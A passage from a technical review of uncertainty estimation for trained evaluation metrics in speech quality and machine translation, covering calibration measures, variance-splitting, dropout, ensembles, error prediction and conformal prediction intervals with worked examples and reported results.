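The remedy is to calculate the tests separately for each group that matters. For cautious uses, the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) recommend maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin rather than the average across bins. The same can be done with languages or quality ranges. But small groups give noisy results. On one synthetic dataset, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that the measures they studied became stable only beyond about 1,000 items, and BVCC's whole test set is barely larger than that.

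### What researchers ask for, and how they test it

Glushkova and colleagues ask that uncertainty estimation not make the scores less accurate and that the estimates reflect how likely the metric is to fail. Valdenegro-Toro sets different expectations for rating noise and model uncertainty. Developers can check an estimate of rating noise against the spread of real listeners' ratings. Model uncertainty has no true value to compare with, so they can only test how the estimate behaves, for instance by checking that it shrinks when the training set grows.

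Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, define the requirements by use. A good estimate should help people to:

- choose which cases to pass to an expert
- find the model's errors
- recognise individual unfamiliar inputs
- notice that a whole dataset has changed
- predict how far accuracy will drop on the changed data

One study compared several specialised uncertainty methods with simple alternatives on seven tabular datasets. For tasks that depend on the model's errors, its ordinary class probabilities did about as well as the specialised methods. For unfamiliar inputs and changed datasets, the distance to the nearest training examples did better than any of them. These were classification problems, so the result may not carry over to a metric that predicts a rating, which has no class probabilities. It is still a good reason to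 include simple baselines in an evaluation, such as a constant error bar or the predicted score itself.

Bouvier and colleagues also list eight earlier papers that have no common set of datasets and tests. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) had already noted that machine learning had no widely adopted calibration measures for regression, although they were common in other fields such as econometrics. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) still found no standard set of measures.

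Wibbeke and colleagues used real, synthetic and deliberately miscalibrated data to study how much the choice of measure matters. The measures often gave conflicting results on whether the same adjustment had improved an estimate, so an author could pick whichever one showed success. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend two measures. One is a calibration error by bins that divides each bin's gap by its stated uncertainty, and the constant estimate would get a perfect score on it. The other multiplies the average interval width by a steep penalty for low coverage, so a metric that reported no uncertainty at all would get the best possible score, 0. Earlier, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared four measures and preferred a calibration error based on confidence levels.

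Calibration errors reported for trained metrics also can't always be compared. Wang and colleagues report an error of 0.034 for speech, and Glushkova and colleagues report 0.014 for English to German translation. The speech figure is in squared rating points and the translation figure is a difference between proportions, so we can't use them to tell which metric has the better uncertainty estimate. If developers released the human score, predicted score and stated standard deviation for every test item, anyone could calculate these measures and compare metrics on the same one.

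## Estimating rating noise and model uncertainty

Rating noise comes from disagreement among listeners and model uncertainty comes from limited training data, so they need different remedies. When listeners disagree about a clip, a developer can get a steadier average by asking more of them to rate it. If the training data included too few similar clips, the developer needs to train the metric on more of them.

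Wang and colleagues attribute rating noise in speech to the subjectivity of listeners and the variety of synthetic voices, and model uncertainty to small training sets and unfamiliar clips. The variety of voices seems to belong under model uncertainty, since a larger training set would cover more of it. For translation, Zerva and colleagues attribute noise to inconsistent annotators and poor reference translations. They attribute model uncertainty to new languages and subjects, and to correct translations that are far from literal.

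### Splitting the variance

Suppose several models have learned from the same ratings, and each predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for the rating of one clip. Pick a model at random and draw a rating Y from its prediction. For any one model, the average of Y² is σ² + μ². Averaged over all the models, it is mean(σ²) + mean(μ²). The variance of Y is the average of Y² minus the square of the average of Y:

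Var(Y) = mean(σ²) + mean(μ²) − (mean(μ))²

The last two terms are the variance of the models' means, which gives

Total variance = mean of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

The mean of the predicted variances estimates rating noise. The variance of the predicted means estimates model uncertainty, because models trained on enough data should make similar predictions.

If three models predict means of 3.2, 3.6 and 4.0, with variances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, rating noise is the average variance, 0.25. The means average 3.6, so model uncertainty is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.107. The total variance is 0.357, which gives a standard deviation of 0.60. If these estimates are right, unlimited training data would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.50. With so few models, the estimate of model uncertainty is rough. Dividing by two instead of three, the usual correction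 for a small sample, would raise it to 0.16.

The formula holds for any set of models, but the labels "rating noise" and "model uncertainty" are accurate only if each model's variance measures just the noise in the ratings and the models disagree about as much as the gaps in the training data warrant.

### A second output for the variance

Heteroscedastic regression gives the network a second output, which predicts the variance ("heteroscedastic" means that the noise differs from item to item). Wang and colleagues kept the standard wav2vec 2.0 design but attached two small sets of layers to it. One set predicts the score ŷ and the other predicts log σ², because working with the logarithm keeps training stable. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the scoring rule described earlier. Without its constant, it is

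(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The training data contain no correct value for σ², so the network learns it from the size of its errors. Suppose the network can't distinguish between the clips in a group, and its squared errors on them average 0.3. The average loss for the group is lowest when σ² is 0.3, so training moves the second output toward the average squared error on clips of that kind.

The loss also gives errors less weight on clips with higher variance, so an error counts a quarter as much at a variance of 0.8 as at 0.2. This helps when a high-variance clip has unreliable ratings. It could do harm when the clip is difficult for the network to score, because training would neglect the clips that the network fits worst.

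This method needs one model and one forward pass (a single run of the network) per clip. In Wang and colleagues' tests on BVCC, it didn't make the scores worse. The mean squared error, given earlier, was 0.203 against 0.223 for the ordinary model, averaged over eight training runs. The rank correlation for systems was 0.932 against 0.930.

### Matching the spread of the ratings

A developer who has each person's rating can train the second output on the raters' actual disagreement. For each item, the developer calculates the mean μ* and variance σ*² of the ratings and treats them as a Gaussian distribution. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the raters' distribution:

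((μ* − μ)² + σ*²) / (2σ²) + ½ log(σ² / σ*²) − ½

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Zerva and colleagues note that if σ*² is fixed close to zero, the formula becomes the heteroscedastic loss plus a constant. KL matching also requires one model and one pass, but it needs data on how far annotators disagreed, which many corpora lack. Zerva and colleagues could use it only with MQM ratings because the WMT direct assessments had no such data.

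The targets are noisy too. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a variance calculated from n of them has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 53 per cent for eight listeners and 100 per cent for three annotators. The spread still contains some useful information. In *Predicting score distribution to improve non-intrusive speech quality estimation*, Faridee and Gamper (2022) added the variance or the histogram of listeners' ratings to the training targets to predict the mean better. The gains were small, at most 0.016 in root-mean-square error and 1 per cent in rank correlation.

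Wang and colleagues tried KL matching on BVCC and found a binned calibration error of 0.752, against 0.046 for heteroscedastic regression. Much of this gap probably arises because KL matching predicts the spread of individual listeners' ratings, while their test compares the predicted variance with the squared error against the mean of eight listeners. The KL model's mean squared error was 0.254, so if its variances were too high throughout, they averaged about 1.0. That is a standard deviation of one rating point, close to how much listeners usually disagree. The reported negative log-likelihood of 1.049 fits this explanation, since a variance of 1.0 for every clip would give 1.046. The KL model may therefore have described individual listeners quite well, but its scores were also less accurate than those of the other models, which the difference in targets doesn't explain.

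### Rescaling by one factor

A network usually fits its training clips more closely than new ones, so a variance learned from training errors is likely to be too small. Wang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor r, which they choose on C held-out clips. With rσ in place of σ, the negative log-likelihood becomes, apart from a constant,

C log r + (1 / (2r²)) × Σ (y − ŷ)² / σ²

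Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives a closed form, so there is no need for a search:

r = √( (1/C) × Σ (y − ŷ)² / σ² )

Suppose three held-out clips have stated variances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 and squared errors of 0.25, 0.16 and 0.64. The ratios of squared error to variance are 2.5, 0.8 and 1.6. Their average is 1.63, so r, the square root, is 1.28. Every standard deviation grows by 28 per cent, even for the second clip, whose variance already exceeded its squared error. The scores and the order of the clips from most to least certain don't change.

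On BVCC, rescaling reduced the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.034 and the negative log-likelihood from 0.657 to 0.632. Both changes were statistically significant. A calibration error of 0.034 means that the stated variance was typically off by about a sixth of the mean squared error.

Wang and colleagues didn't compare their variance estimates with a constant variance. If every clip had a variance of 0.203, equal to the mean squared error, the negative log-likelihood would be 0.622, slightly better than their 0.632. That comparison favours the constant, which would be set on the test clips, but their likelihood and calibration results still don't show that a separate variance for each clip is an improvement. Selective prediction provides better evidence, because the error on the clips they kept fell as they lowered the maximum uncertainty allowed. This could not happen with a constant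 variance.

Glushkova and colleagues replace σ² with ασ² + β, using two parameters instead of one, and choose α and β to minimise the calibration error by confidence level. A positive β sets a minimum width for the intervals. If α is small and β is large, the adjusted variance is almost constant.

### Repeated passes with dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off for scoring, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and score the same item many times, with different units switched off each time. If four passes give 3.5, 3.7, 3.2 and 3.6, the score is their average, 3.5, and the estimate of model uncertainty is their variance, 0.035. Supporters of the method interpret the passes as samples from the networks compatible with the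 training data.

The method works with a single existing model, provided it was trained with dropout, but it requires many passes. Wang and colleagues used 25, with half the units switched off in the layers after the encoder. Their model's two outputs, the score and the predicted log σ², both vary between passes, so they calculated the variance of each. The variance of log σ² measures how uncertain the noise estimate is, and they found it more useful than the score variance for flagging unfamiliar speech.

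Glushkova and colleagues ran COMET 100 times per sentence with a dropout rate of 0.1. They had to apply dropout throughout the network, because applying it only to the final layers was ineffective. They could have used fewer passes, since in a tuning experiment on English to German, the correlation between uncertainty and error rose only from 0.200 with 25 passes to 0.210 with 200, and the calibration error barely changed.

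Glushkova and colleagues found that the size of the raw variance depended strongly on the dropout rate, the number of passes and the language pair, so they rescaled it.

Dropout can also make the score worse. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* retrained several methods on WMT data from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on 116,000 translations from 2023, without references. With 100 dropout passes, uncertainty correlated with error at 0.333, the best in the comparison. But the average score from those passes correlated with human scores at only 0.281, against 0.327 for the score from one ordinary pass. When the researchers paired the ordinary score with the uncertainty from dropout, the correlation with error dropped to 0.134. Dropout may therefore cause some of the errors that its variance predicts.

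### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The average of their predictions is the score, and the variance of their predictions estimates model uncertainty, as with dropout. If each network also predicts a variance, the average of those variances estimates rating noise. An ensemble of five takes five times as much training as a single network and five passes per item.

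Glushkova and colleagues built an ensemble from the published COMET model and four new copies they trained. Each copy for direct assessments took about 34 hours to train on a single GPU. They tested the ensemble and dropout on nine language pairs from the 2020 WMT campaign, using part of the test data for rescaling. Both methods had lower calibration errors than a constant uncertainty estimate in every pair. For English to German, the errors were 0.014 for dropout, 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.079 for the constant. On negative log-likelihood, neither method beat the constant for Chinese to English or English to Inuktitut.

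The ensemble's scores were more accurate than dropout's in all nine language pairs, but its uncertainty estimates weren't consistently better. Their correlation with error was 0.477 for English to Chinese, against 0.064 for dropout, but only 0.093 for English to Japanese, against 0.165 for dropout. Glushkova and colleagues preferred dropout overall because an ensemble requires training several models.

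They also used a different dataset to predict how much editing a translation would need. Correlations between uncertainty and error were mostly higher there, between 0.38 and 0.50 in three of the four language pairs. They suggest this is because the amount of editing is less subjective than a quality rating, so less rating noise obscures the errors the model could have avoided.

### Predicting the error directly

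Instead of inferring uncertainty from disagreement between models, a developer can train a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be. Zerva and colleagues do this for COMET in four steps:

1. Train the metric on one set of rated translations.
2. Score a separate set with it and record the absolute error ε* = |ŷ − y| for each translation.
3. Train a second model to predict that error from the source, the translation, the reference and the metric's score.
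4. For a new translation, run the metric first and then the error predictor.

The second model's loss has the same form as the heteroscedastic one, (ε*)² / (2ε̂²) + ½ log ε̂², where ε* is the metric's actual error and ε̂ is the predicted error. The method needs a second set of ratings because the metric's errors on its own training data would be misleadingly small. It also needs two models and two passes. Starting the second model from the metric's weights helped slightly.

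*Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* needs only one model and one pass. Its network predicts both the score and the score's absolute error, using separate outputs trained on the same data. Training prevents the error term from altering the score. The predicted error correlated with the true error at 0.228, compared with 0.216 for a separate error predictor, and the scores were about as accurate as those of an ordinary model.

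### How the methods compare on COMET

Zerva and colleagues tested the methods on direct assessments for 16 language pairs from 2020 and on MQM ratings for three pairs from 2021. For most methods, they first fine-tuned the metric on MQM ratings from 2020. The correlations in the table are between stated uncertainty and absolute error:

| Method | Models | Passes per translation | Correlation, direct assessments | Correlation, MQM |
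|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1 | 100 | 0.106 | 0.179 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 1 | 1 | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| Heteroscedastic regression with dropout | 1 | 100 | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| KL matching | 1 | 1 | not tested | 0.296 |
| Direct error prediction | 2 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.285 |

Heteroscedastic regression offers the best balance of quality and compute. With a single pass, it gives better uncertainty estimates than dropout or the ensemble on both direct assessments and MQM ratings. Adding dropout improves the uncertainty estimates further on direct assessments, but it takes 100 times as many passes and lowers the scores' correlation with human ratings from 0.444 to 0.429. On MQM, adding dropout hardly changes the result.

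The correlations differ widely between language pairs, which the averages don't show. Heteroscedastic regression reached a correlation of 0.728 for English to Chinese, but it didn't go much above 0.25 for any other pair. For translation into English, most methods averaged below 0.1, and only the combination with dropout did better, at 0.176. For Polish to English, for example, heteroscedastic regression had a correlation of 0.045, so adopting it there would bring almost no benefit.

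Results also depend on the ratings used for training. Without fine-tuning on MQM data, the correlation for heteroscedastic regression fell to between 0.08 and 0.13 in the three MQM pairs, no better than dropout. A variance learned from one rating method evidently doesn't carry over well to another. The test data matter too. On English to German MQM ratings, dropout's correlation was 0.409 in Glushkova and colleagues' tests on 2020 data, but only 0.132 in Zerva and colleagues' tests on 2021 data.

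Glushkova and colleagues also tested how well their method could find the worst 2 per cent of about 5,000 English-to-German translations without human references. They used another system's translations as references, then ranked the candidates by the probability that their quality fell below a threshold. This found about as many of the bad translations as ranking by score for short lists, and more for longer ones.

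### Speech metrics that predict a distribution

For speech, Liang, Cumlin and colleagues (2023), in *DeePMOS*, trained a network to predict a mean and variance for the MOS before Wang and colleagues' paper appeared. The network takes a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and predicts both values for each frame, then averages them. It learned from 13,580 clips from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, each with at most four ratings. To limit the effect of these noisy labels, they added small random changes to the scores and trained a second copy of the network that follows a running average of the first.

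Liang and colleagues compared the likelihood of the human scores under DeePMOS's predicted distributions with the likelihood under a single Gaussian fitted to all the scores. Wang and colleagues are therefore a little unfair when they object that the DeePMOS paper ignored the extra information in the distribution in testing. The median likelihood was higher with DeePMOS, at 0.426 against 0.343. But the lower quartile was 0.158 against 0.210, so on its worst clips DeePMOS did worse than a distribution that ignores the clip, as one would expect from overconfidence. The two clips the paper shows in detail have predicted standard deviations of 0.585 and 0.540, while the typical error over the test set was 0.70.

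*FUSE-MOS* (Hoq, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines wav2vec 2.0 with the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also predicts a mean and standard deviation. It is accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.191 for its best run on BVCC. Hoq and colleagues suggest that it is better calibrated than DNSMOS Pro, an earlier predictor of the same type, because its standard deviations vary more and its scores are more accurate. Neither fact shows that the standard deviations match the errors, and the paper reports no measure of calibration.

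They tried to use the uncertainty to clean the training data. They removed the roughly 10 per cent of clips with the highest predicted standard deviation and retrained the network, and the mean squared error rose from 0.199 to 0.214. They took this as evidence that the system copes well with less data, but they didn't compare it with removing clips at random, so the result doesn't show whether the removed clips had unreliable ratings or were hard and worth learning from.

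*DNSMOS-C* (2026) says that predicting a distribution often makes the scores themselves more accurate. Hoq and colleagues' experiments give mixed support. With the Gaussian likelihood, the error of a standard wav2vec 2.0 predictor fell from 0.453 to 0.389 on the 2018 challenge data but stayed at 0.212 on BVCC. The error rose from 0.241 to 0.266 in a version of FUSE-MOS with only the wav2vec 2.0 encoder.

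A Gaussian also assigns some probability to scores below 1 and above 5. A later version of DeePMOS avoids this by using a beta distribution, which has fixed limits. Cumlin and colleagues keep the Gaussian but predict several aspects of quality jointly, so their model can also represent how uncertainty about one aspect relates to uncertainty about another.

### Three hard cases

In the earlier example, four listeners rate a clip 1 and four rate it 5, perhaps because the voice is clear but sounds robotic. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4. This variance is all rating noise, so if several models all predicted 3, their agreement would correctly indicate low model uncertainty. KL matching would train the network to predict the variance of 4. Heteroscedastic regression uses only the mean, so a network that predicted 3 would have no error on this clip, and the loss would not push it to raise its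 predicted variance. It could learn about the noise only from many similar clips, each rated by a different group of eight listeners, and the variance of those panel means would be about 4/8, or 0.5.

Even with the correct variance, a Gaussian would describe these listeners badly. With mean 3 and variance 4, it peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave, and puts about a third of its probability outside the scale. A predicted histogram, one of the training targets Faridee and Gamper tried, could show both groups.

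The uncertainty caused by a poor or ambiguous reference translation is harder to classify. Zerva and colleagues treat it as noise because more training data wouldn't fix the reference. But such a reference doesn't necessarily make raters disagree, since bilingual raters can judge the translation against the source. The uncertainty comes from the metric's input, and a better reference could remove it.

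Zerva and colleagues tested this case on English to German translations with four human-rated references each. They took the best and worst reference for each translation, kept the pairs that differed by at least 10 MQM points, and checked which reference led to lower uncertainty. Heteroscedastic regression and KL matching gave lower uncertainty with the better reference far more often than dropout, the ensemble or direct error prediction did. The networks had apparently learned to treat some references as unreliable. When the researchers applied the methods to BLEURT, which doesn't take the source sentence as input, heteroscedastic regression lost its advantage over dropout. They suggest that recognising a bad reference requires the source.

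Extra references also help. In an English to German test by Glushkova and colleagues, averaging over three references instead of using one chosen at random reduced the mean predicted variance from 0.825 to 0.702. The correlation with human ratings also rose, from 0.402 to 0.455, which matters because averaging tends to reduce variance whether or not the scores improve.

The third case is a clear recording in an accent that the training data lacked. Suppose listeners agree on a rating of about 4, but the metric gives it 2.4. Rating noise is low, and model uncertainty should be high. The variance output may not show this, because it was trained only on errors for familiar accents. An ensemble would show it only if its members disagreed. Networks with the same pretrained encoder and training ratings might all treat the accent as distortion and predict about 2.4. The variance of their means would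 then be close to zero, and so would the formula's estimate of model uncertainty.

Listeners might also disagree more about an accent they rarely hear. Rating noise would then be high as well, but the network would have no basis for estimating it until its training data included the accent. An estimate of rating noise is a prediction, so model uncertainty affects it as much as it affects the score.

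### Where the two kinds can't be separated

Heteroscedastic regression learns from the gap between the score and the panel's mean rating. As explained earlier, the expected square of that gap is v + σ²/k, the metric's own squared error plus the variance of individual ratings divided by the number of listeners. The second output learns this sum, so its estimate of rating noise includes some of the model's own error. For Wang and colleagues' predictor, the total averages about 0.20. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, rating noise with eight listeners is 0.125, and the remaining 0.075, more than a third of the total, is error that a better metric could avoid. Adding the variance between models could then count part of that error twice.

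Rescaling can further mix model uncertainty with rating noise. Glushkova and colleagues start with the variance between passes or between models, which is meant to measure model uncertainty, and adjust it until their intervals contain the right share of human scores. Because human scores include rating noise, the adjusted variance estimates total uncertainty.

Direct error prediction has the same limitation. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* calls its predicted error epistemic, but the target is the gap between the metric and a human score, which includes noise in the human score. Zerva and colleagues sometimes say their error predictor captures epistemic uncertainty and sometimes say it captures total uncertainty. They suspect that it responds to noisy data as well as unfamiliar data, but say that further experiments are needed to confirm this.

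Image classification provides a more direct test. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) used disagreement among human annotators as the ground truth for noise. Estimators based on a standard formula for separating noise from model uncertainty performed worse than theory suggests they should. One method, based on distance from the training data, was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement. The paper describes this as a strength, because the method could measure model uncertainty alone, with a separate estimator for noise. The equivalent for trained metrics would be to combine KL matching with a measure of distance from the training clips.

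Developers who have individual ratings can also separate rating noise from model error on average. They can estimate the noise, σ²/k, from the spread within each panel and subtract it from the mean squared error. For Wang and colleagues' predictor, on the same assumption as before, that would leave 0.078, a typical error of 0.28 points. This doesn't show which clips have the larger errors. It also doesn't show how much of the 0.078 more training data would remove, because some of it may come from the network's design.

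## Prediction intervals and their coverage guarantees

Most uncertainty methods for trained metrics give a standard deviation. To turn it into an interval, a developer has to assume that the errors follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and the interval is not guaranteed to contain the human score as often as it should. Zerva and Martins built 90 per cent intervals for COMET from Monte Carlo dropout, and only 24 per cent of the human scores fell inside them.

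Two other methods don't assume a shape for the error distribution. Quantile regression trains the metric to predict the ends of the interval. Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from the metric's errors on rated items outside the training set, and it has a proven coverage guarantee.

### Quantile regression

The 0.95 quantile of a clip's rating is the value that the rating has a 95 per cent chance of falling below. A 90 per cent interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, so the network needs an output for each. To learn the quantile at level τ, training minimises the pinball loss. For a rating y and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

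τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is not

At τ = 0.95, a rating one point above the prediction q adds 0.95 to the loss and a rating one point below adds only 0.05, so training pushes the prediction up. A small increase in q reduces the loss by τ per unit for each rating above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for each rating below. These effects balance when a share τ of the ratings lies below q, which makes q the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the prediction is the median.

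An interval between predicted quantiles can extend further on one side of the median than the other, which suits a clip near the top of the scale. But these intervals, like those based on a variance learned in training, tend to be too narrow for new clips. When Zerva and Martins trained COMET to predict quantiles, its 90 per cent intervals contained 78 per cent of the human scores.

### Split conformal prediction

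Split conformal prediction corrects the width with a calibration set, a group of rated items that the developer keeps out of training. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Train the metric, then leave it unchanged.
2. Score the n calibration items and record each absolute error |y − ŷ|.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses allowed.
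4. Give every new item the interval ŷ ± that error.

Suppose the calibration set has 19 clips, with these errors in order:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68, 0.77, 0.90, 1.30

For a 90 per cent target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 0.90, so a new clip that scores 3.6 gets an interval from 2.7 to 4.5. For a 95 per cent target, k is 19 and the half-width is the largest error, 1.30. For 99 per cent, k would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the interval must span the whole scale to guarantee coverage. A 99 per cent target needs at least 99 calibration clips.

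The proof assumes that the calibration clips and the new clip are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If there are no ties among the 19 calibration errors and the new clip's error, exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20. The new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 per cent.

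In general the probability is k / (n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least that number and less than one above it, so

1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

Ties can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the metric is poor. A metric that returned random scores would still have the right coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to be useful.

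The probability in the proof is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new clips. A developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be higher or lower than that average. If the clips are independent draws and the target is 90 per cent, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 6.5 percentage points for sets of 19 clips and 0.9 points for sets of 1,000. Zerva and Martins suggest a calibration set size of about 1,000 as reasonable for most purposes.

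The calibration ratings also determine what the interval predicts. If each rating is the mean of eight listeners' scores, the guarantee applies only to the mean score from another panel of eight.

### Intervals that vary in width

The simple version gives every clip the same half-width. To vary it, a developer can divide each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate δ for that item, find the k-th smallest ratio q̂, and use the interval ŷ ± q̂δ. The ratios are as exchangeable as the errors were, so the coverage proof still holds. The original intervals, ŷ ± δ, were about right if q̂ is 1 and needed to be eight times as wide if it is 8. Wang and colleagues also rescale by a single factor, but theirs comes from the average squared error instead of a quantile of the errors.

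Conformalised quantile regression starts from the two predicted quantiles. For each calibration item, it calculates

max(lower quantile − y, y − upper quantile)

This value is positive if the rating falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. With quantiles of 2.8 and 4.2, a rating of 4.5 gives 0.3 and a rating of 3.9 gives −0.3. The k-th smallest of these values, Q, is the correction, and the final interval runs from the lower quantile minus Q to the upper quantile plus Q. If Q is 0.2, this clip's interval becomes 2.6 to 4.4, while a clip with quantiles of 3.4 and 3.8 gets 3.2 to 4.0. Both ends move by the same amount for every clip, but the widths differ because the network predicted different quantiles. If Q is negative, the intervals shrink.

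A conformal predictive distribution gives a probability distribution over all possible human scores. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) applies the method to translation. For each calibration item, it takes the human score minus the metric score, multiplies this error by the ratio of the new item's estimated difficulty to the calibration item's, and adds the result to the new item's metric score. Suppose the metric gives a translation 3.6, and the translation's estimated difficulty is twice that of a calibration item whose human score was 0.4 below its metric score. That calibration item contributes the value 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8. The sorted values form the steps of a cumulative distribution. With 19 calibration items, if four of the values are below 3.0, the probability that the human score is below 3.0 is between 4/20 and 5/20,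 and a random number determines where in that range. A user can read off an interval at any level, or the chance that a translation is too poor to publish.

### Results for translation metrics

Zerva and Martins trained COMET on direct assessments from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on 16 language pairs from 2020. They drew the calibration items at random from the same 2020 data, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The table shows coverage for a 90 per cent target. "Rescaled" refers to Glushkova and colleagues' adjustment, which minimises the calibration error across all confidence levels.

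| Method | Original coverage | Rescaled | Conformal | Factor q̂ | Average conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.01 | 2.63 |
| Ensemble | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 7.06 | 3.07 |
| Quantile regression | 77.8% | not tested | 90.2% | 1.44 | 2.41 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 82.2% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| Direct error prediction | 86.2% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.14 | 2.49 |

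Dropout and ensembles probably have such low initial coverage because they don't account for noise in the ratings. Rescaling improved their coverage but worsened that of the better methods, since the error at 90 per cent can be large even when the average over all confidence levels is good. Conformal prediction brought every method's coverage close to its target. This was expected because the calibration and test items were randomly sampled from the same data, which made them exchangeable.

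The interval widths are more useful than the coverage for comparing the methods. Each annotator's scores are standardised to a standard deviation of 1. If the test scores are roughly normal with that spread, a fixed interval 3.29 wide would contain 90 per cent of them without using a metric. Heteroscedastic regression's intervals are about 30 per cent narrower than that, and the ensemble's are only 7 per cent narrower.

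Coverage also differed widely between language pairs, even when it was 90 per cent overall. With dropout, coverage after the correction ranged from 98 per cent for English to Chinese down to 81 per cent for Tamil to English, and it was below 90 per cent for most translations into English. In Zerva and Martins's results, coverage ranged from 86 to 94 per cent with heteroscedastic regression and from 79 to 97 per cent with direct error prediction, although they describe direct error prediction as the most balanced method. When Zerva and Martins calculated a separate q̂ for each language pair, coverage for every pair and method was between 88 and 92 per cent.

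Translation quality was harder to correct for. Among the translations that people rated worst, at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, the dropout intervals contained fewer than half of the human scores. Zerva and Martins divided the calibration set into bins by human score, with at least 200 translations in each, and calculated a q̂ for each bin. A new translation has no human score, so they chose its bin using COMET's prediction. Coverage for the worst translations rose but remained far below 90 per cent. If COMET's score for a bad translation is too high, the translation is also put in the wrong bin, so the correction fails on the errors that matter most. Bins based on the uncertainty estimate worked much better, because that estimate is available for new translations.

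Giovannotti tested a conformal method on six language pairs without reference translations. The model was a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa with a nearest-neighbour regressor on top, and the baseline was a Gaussian with one variance for all sentences. After Giovannotti shuffled the data to make the training, calibration and test sets alike, the conformal method's calibration error was between 1.1 and 2.1 per cent, compared with 2.8 to 13.9 per cent for the baseline. On the original splits, the conformal method did worse than the baseline for three of the six pairs. The original splits are probably the better guide to how the method would perform in practice, because a user can't shuffle future translations into the calibration set.

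The better calibration did not help identify bad translations. The AUC for detecting the worst tenth of translations was almost the same for both methods, between 0.62 and 0.92 depending on the language pair. The intervals were also wide. For Estonian to English, the average 90 per cent interval covered about 55 points on the original scale of 0 to 100. An interval that wide can include scores for translations with major mistakes as well as scores for translations that closely preserve the meaning.

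### ConformalMOS

Elelu and colleagues applied the simple version of split conformal prediction to speech. Their predictor uses a frozen audio encoder, M2D2, and a small network that assigns probabilities to evenly spaced values from 1 to 5. In training, each clip's target is a small bell curve around its MOS, so that small errors are penalized less than large ones. The predicted score is the probability-weighted average of these values. They trained the predictor on 4,477 BVCC clips and used its errors on another 497 to set the interval's half-width.

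The system-level mean squared error was 0.080, against 0.086 for FUSE-MOS. This measures the accuracy of the scores, not the intervals. Elelu and colleagues obtained it with a 95 per cent target, and reported errors of 0.081 to 0.083 with other targets. The target affects only the interval, so these differences presumably come from separate training runs, and the advantage over FUSE-MOS is not much larger than the differences. For individual clips, the mean squared error was 0.228, compared with 0.165 for the UTMOS ensemble. If the errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error of 0.228 implies a 95 per cent interval of about 0.9 points on either side of the score.

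Every clip gets the same half-width, so the intervals can't be used to identify which scores are less reliable. Their widths differ only when they are cut off at 1 or 5. A clip that scores 4.8 therefore has a narrower interval than one that scores 3, even if the metric is less reliable on it. The calibration errors are fixed before any new clip arrives, so they can't be used to detect a shift in new data, although Elelu and colleagues suggest that larger errors signal one. They also list calibrated uncertainty for unfamiliar speech as a contribution, but acknowledge that performance outside BVCC is untested.

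Coverage on BVCC was close to most targets with M2D2. With a wav2vec encoder it fell short of the 99 per cent target, which Elelu and colleagues attribute to less accurate predictions. But under the proof, a weak predictor should get wide intervals with the right coverage, which suggests a different explanation. At 99 per cent, the half-width is the 494th smallest of 497 calibration errors, so it depends on only a few clips. The calibration clips also came from BVCC's training portion, which lacks some of the systems, speakers and listeners in the test set, so the two sets weren't strictly exchangeable.

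### Language models as judges

Conformal prediction needs only scores and some human ratings, so it also works for a language model prompted to rate text. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods on three judge models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). Most methods used a regression model to predict an interval for the human rating from the judge's log probabilities for each rating from 1 to 5. The data were 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 1,400 dialogue summaries (DialSumm) and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers each. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

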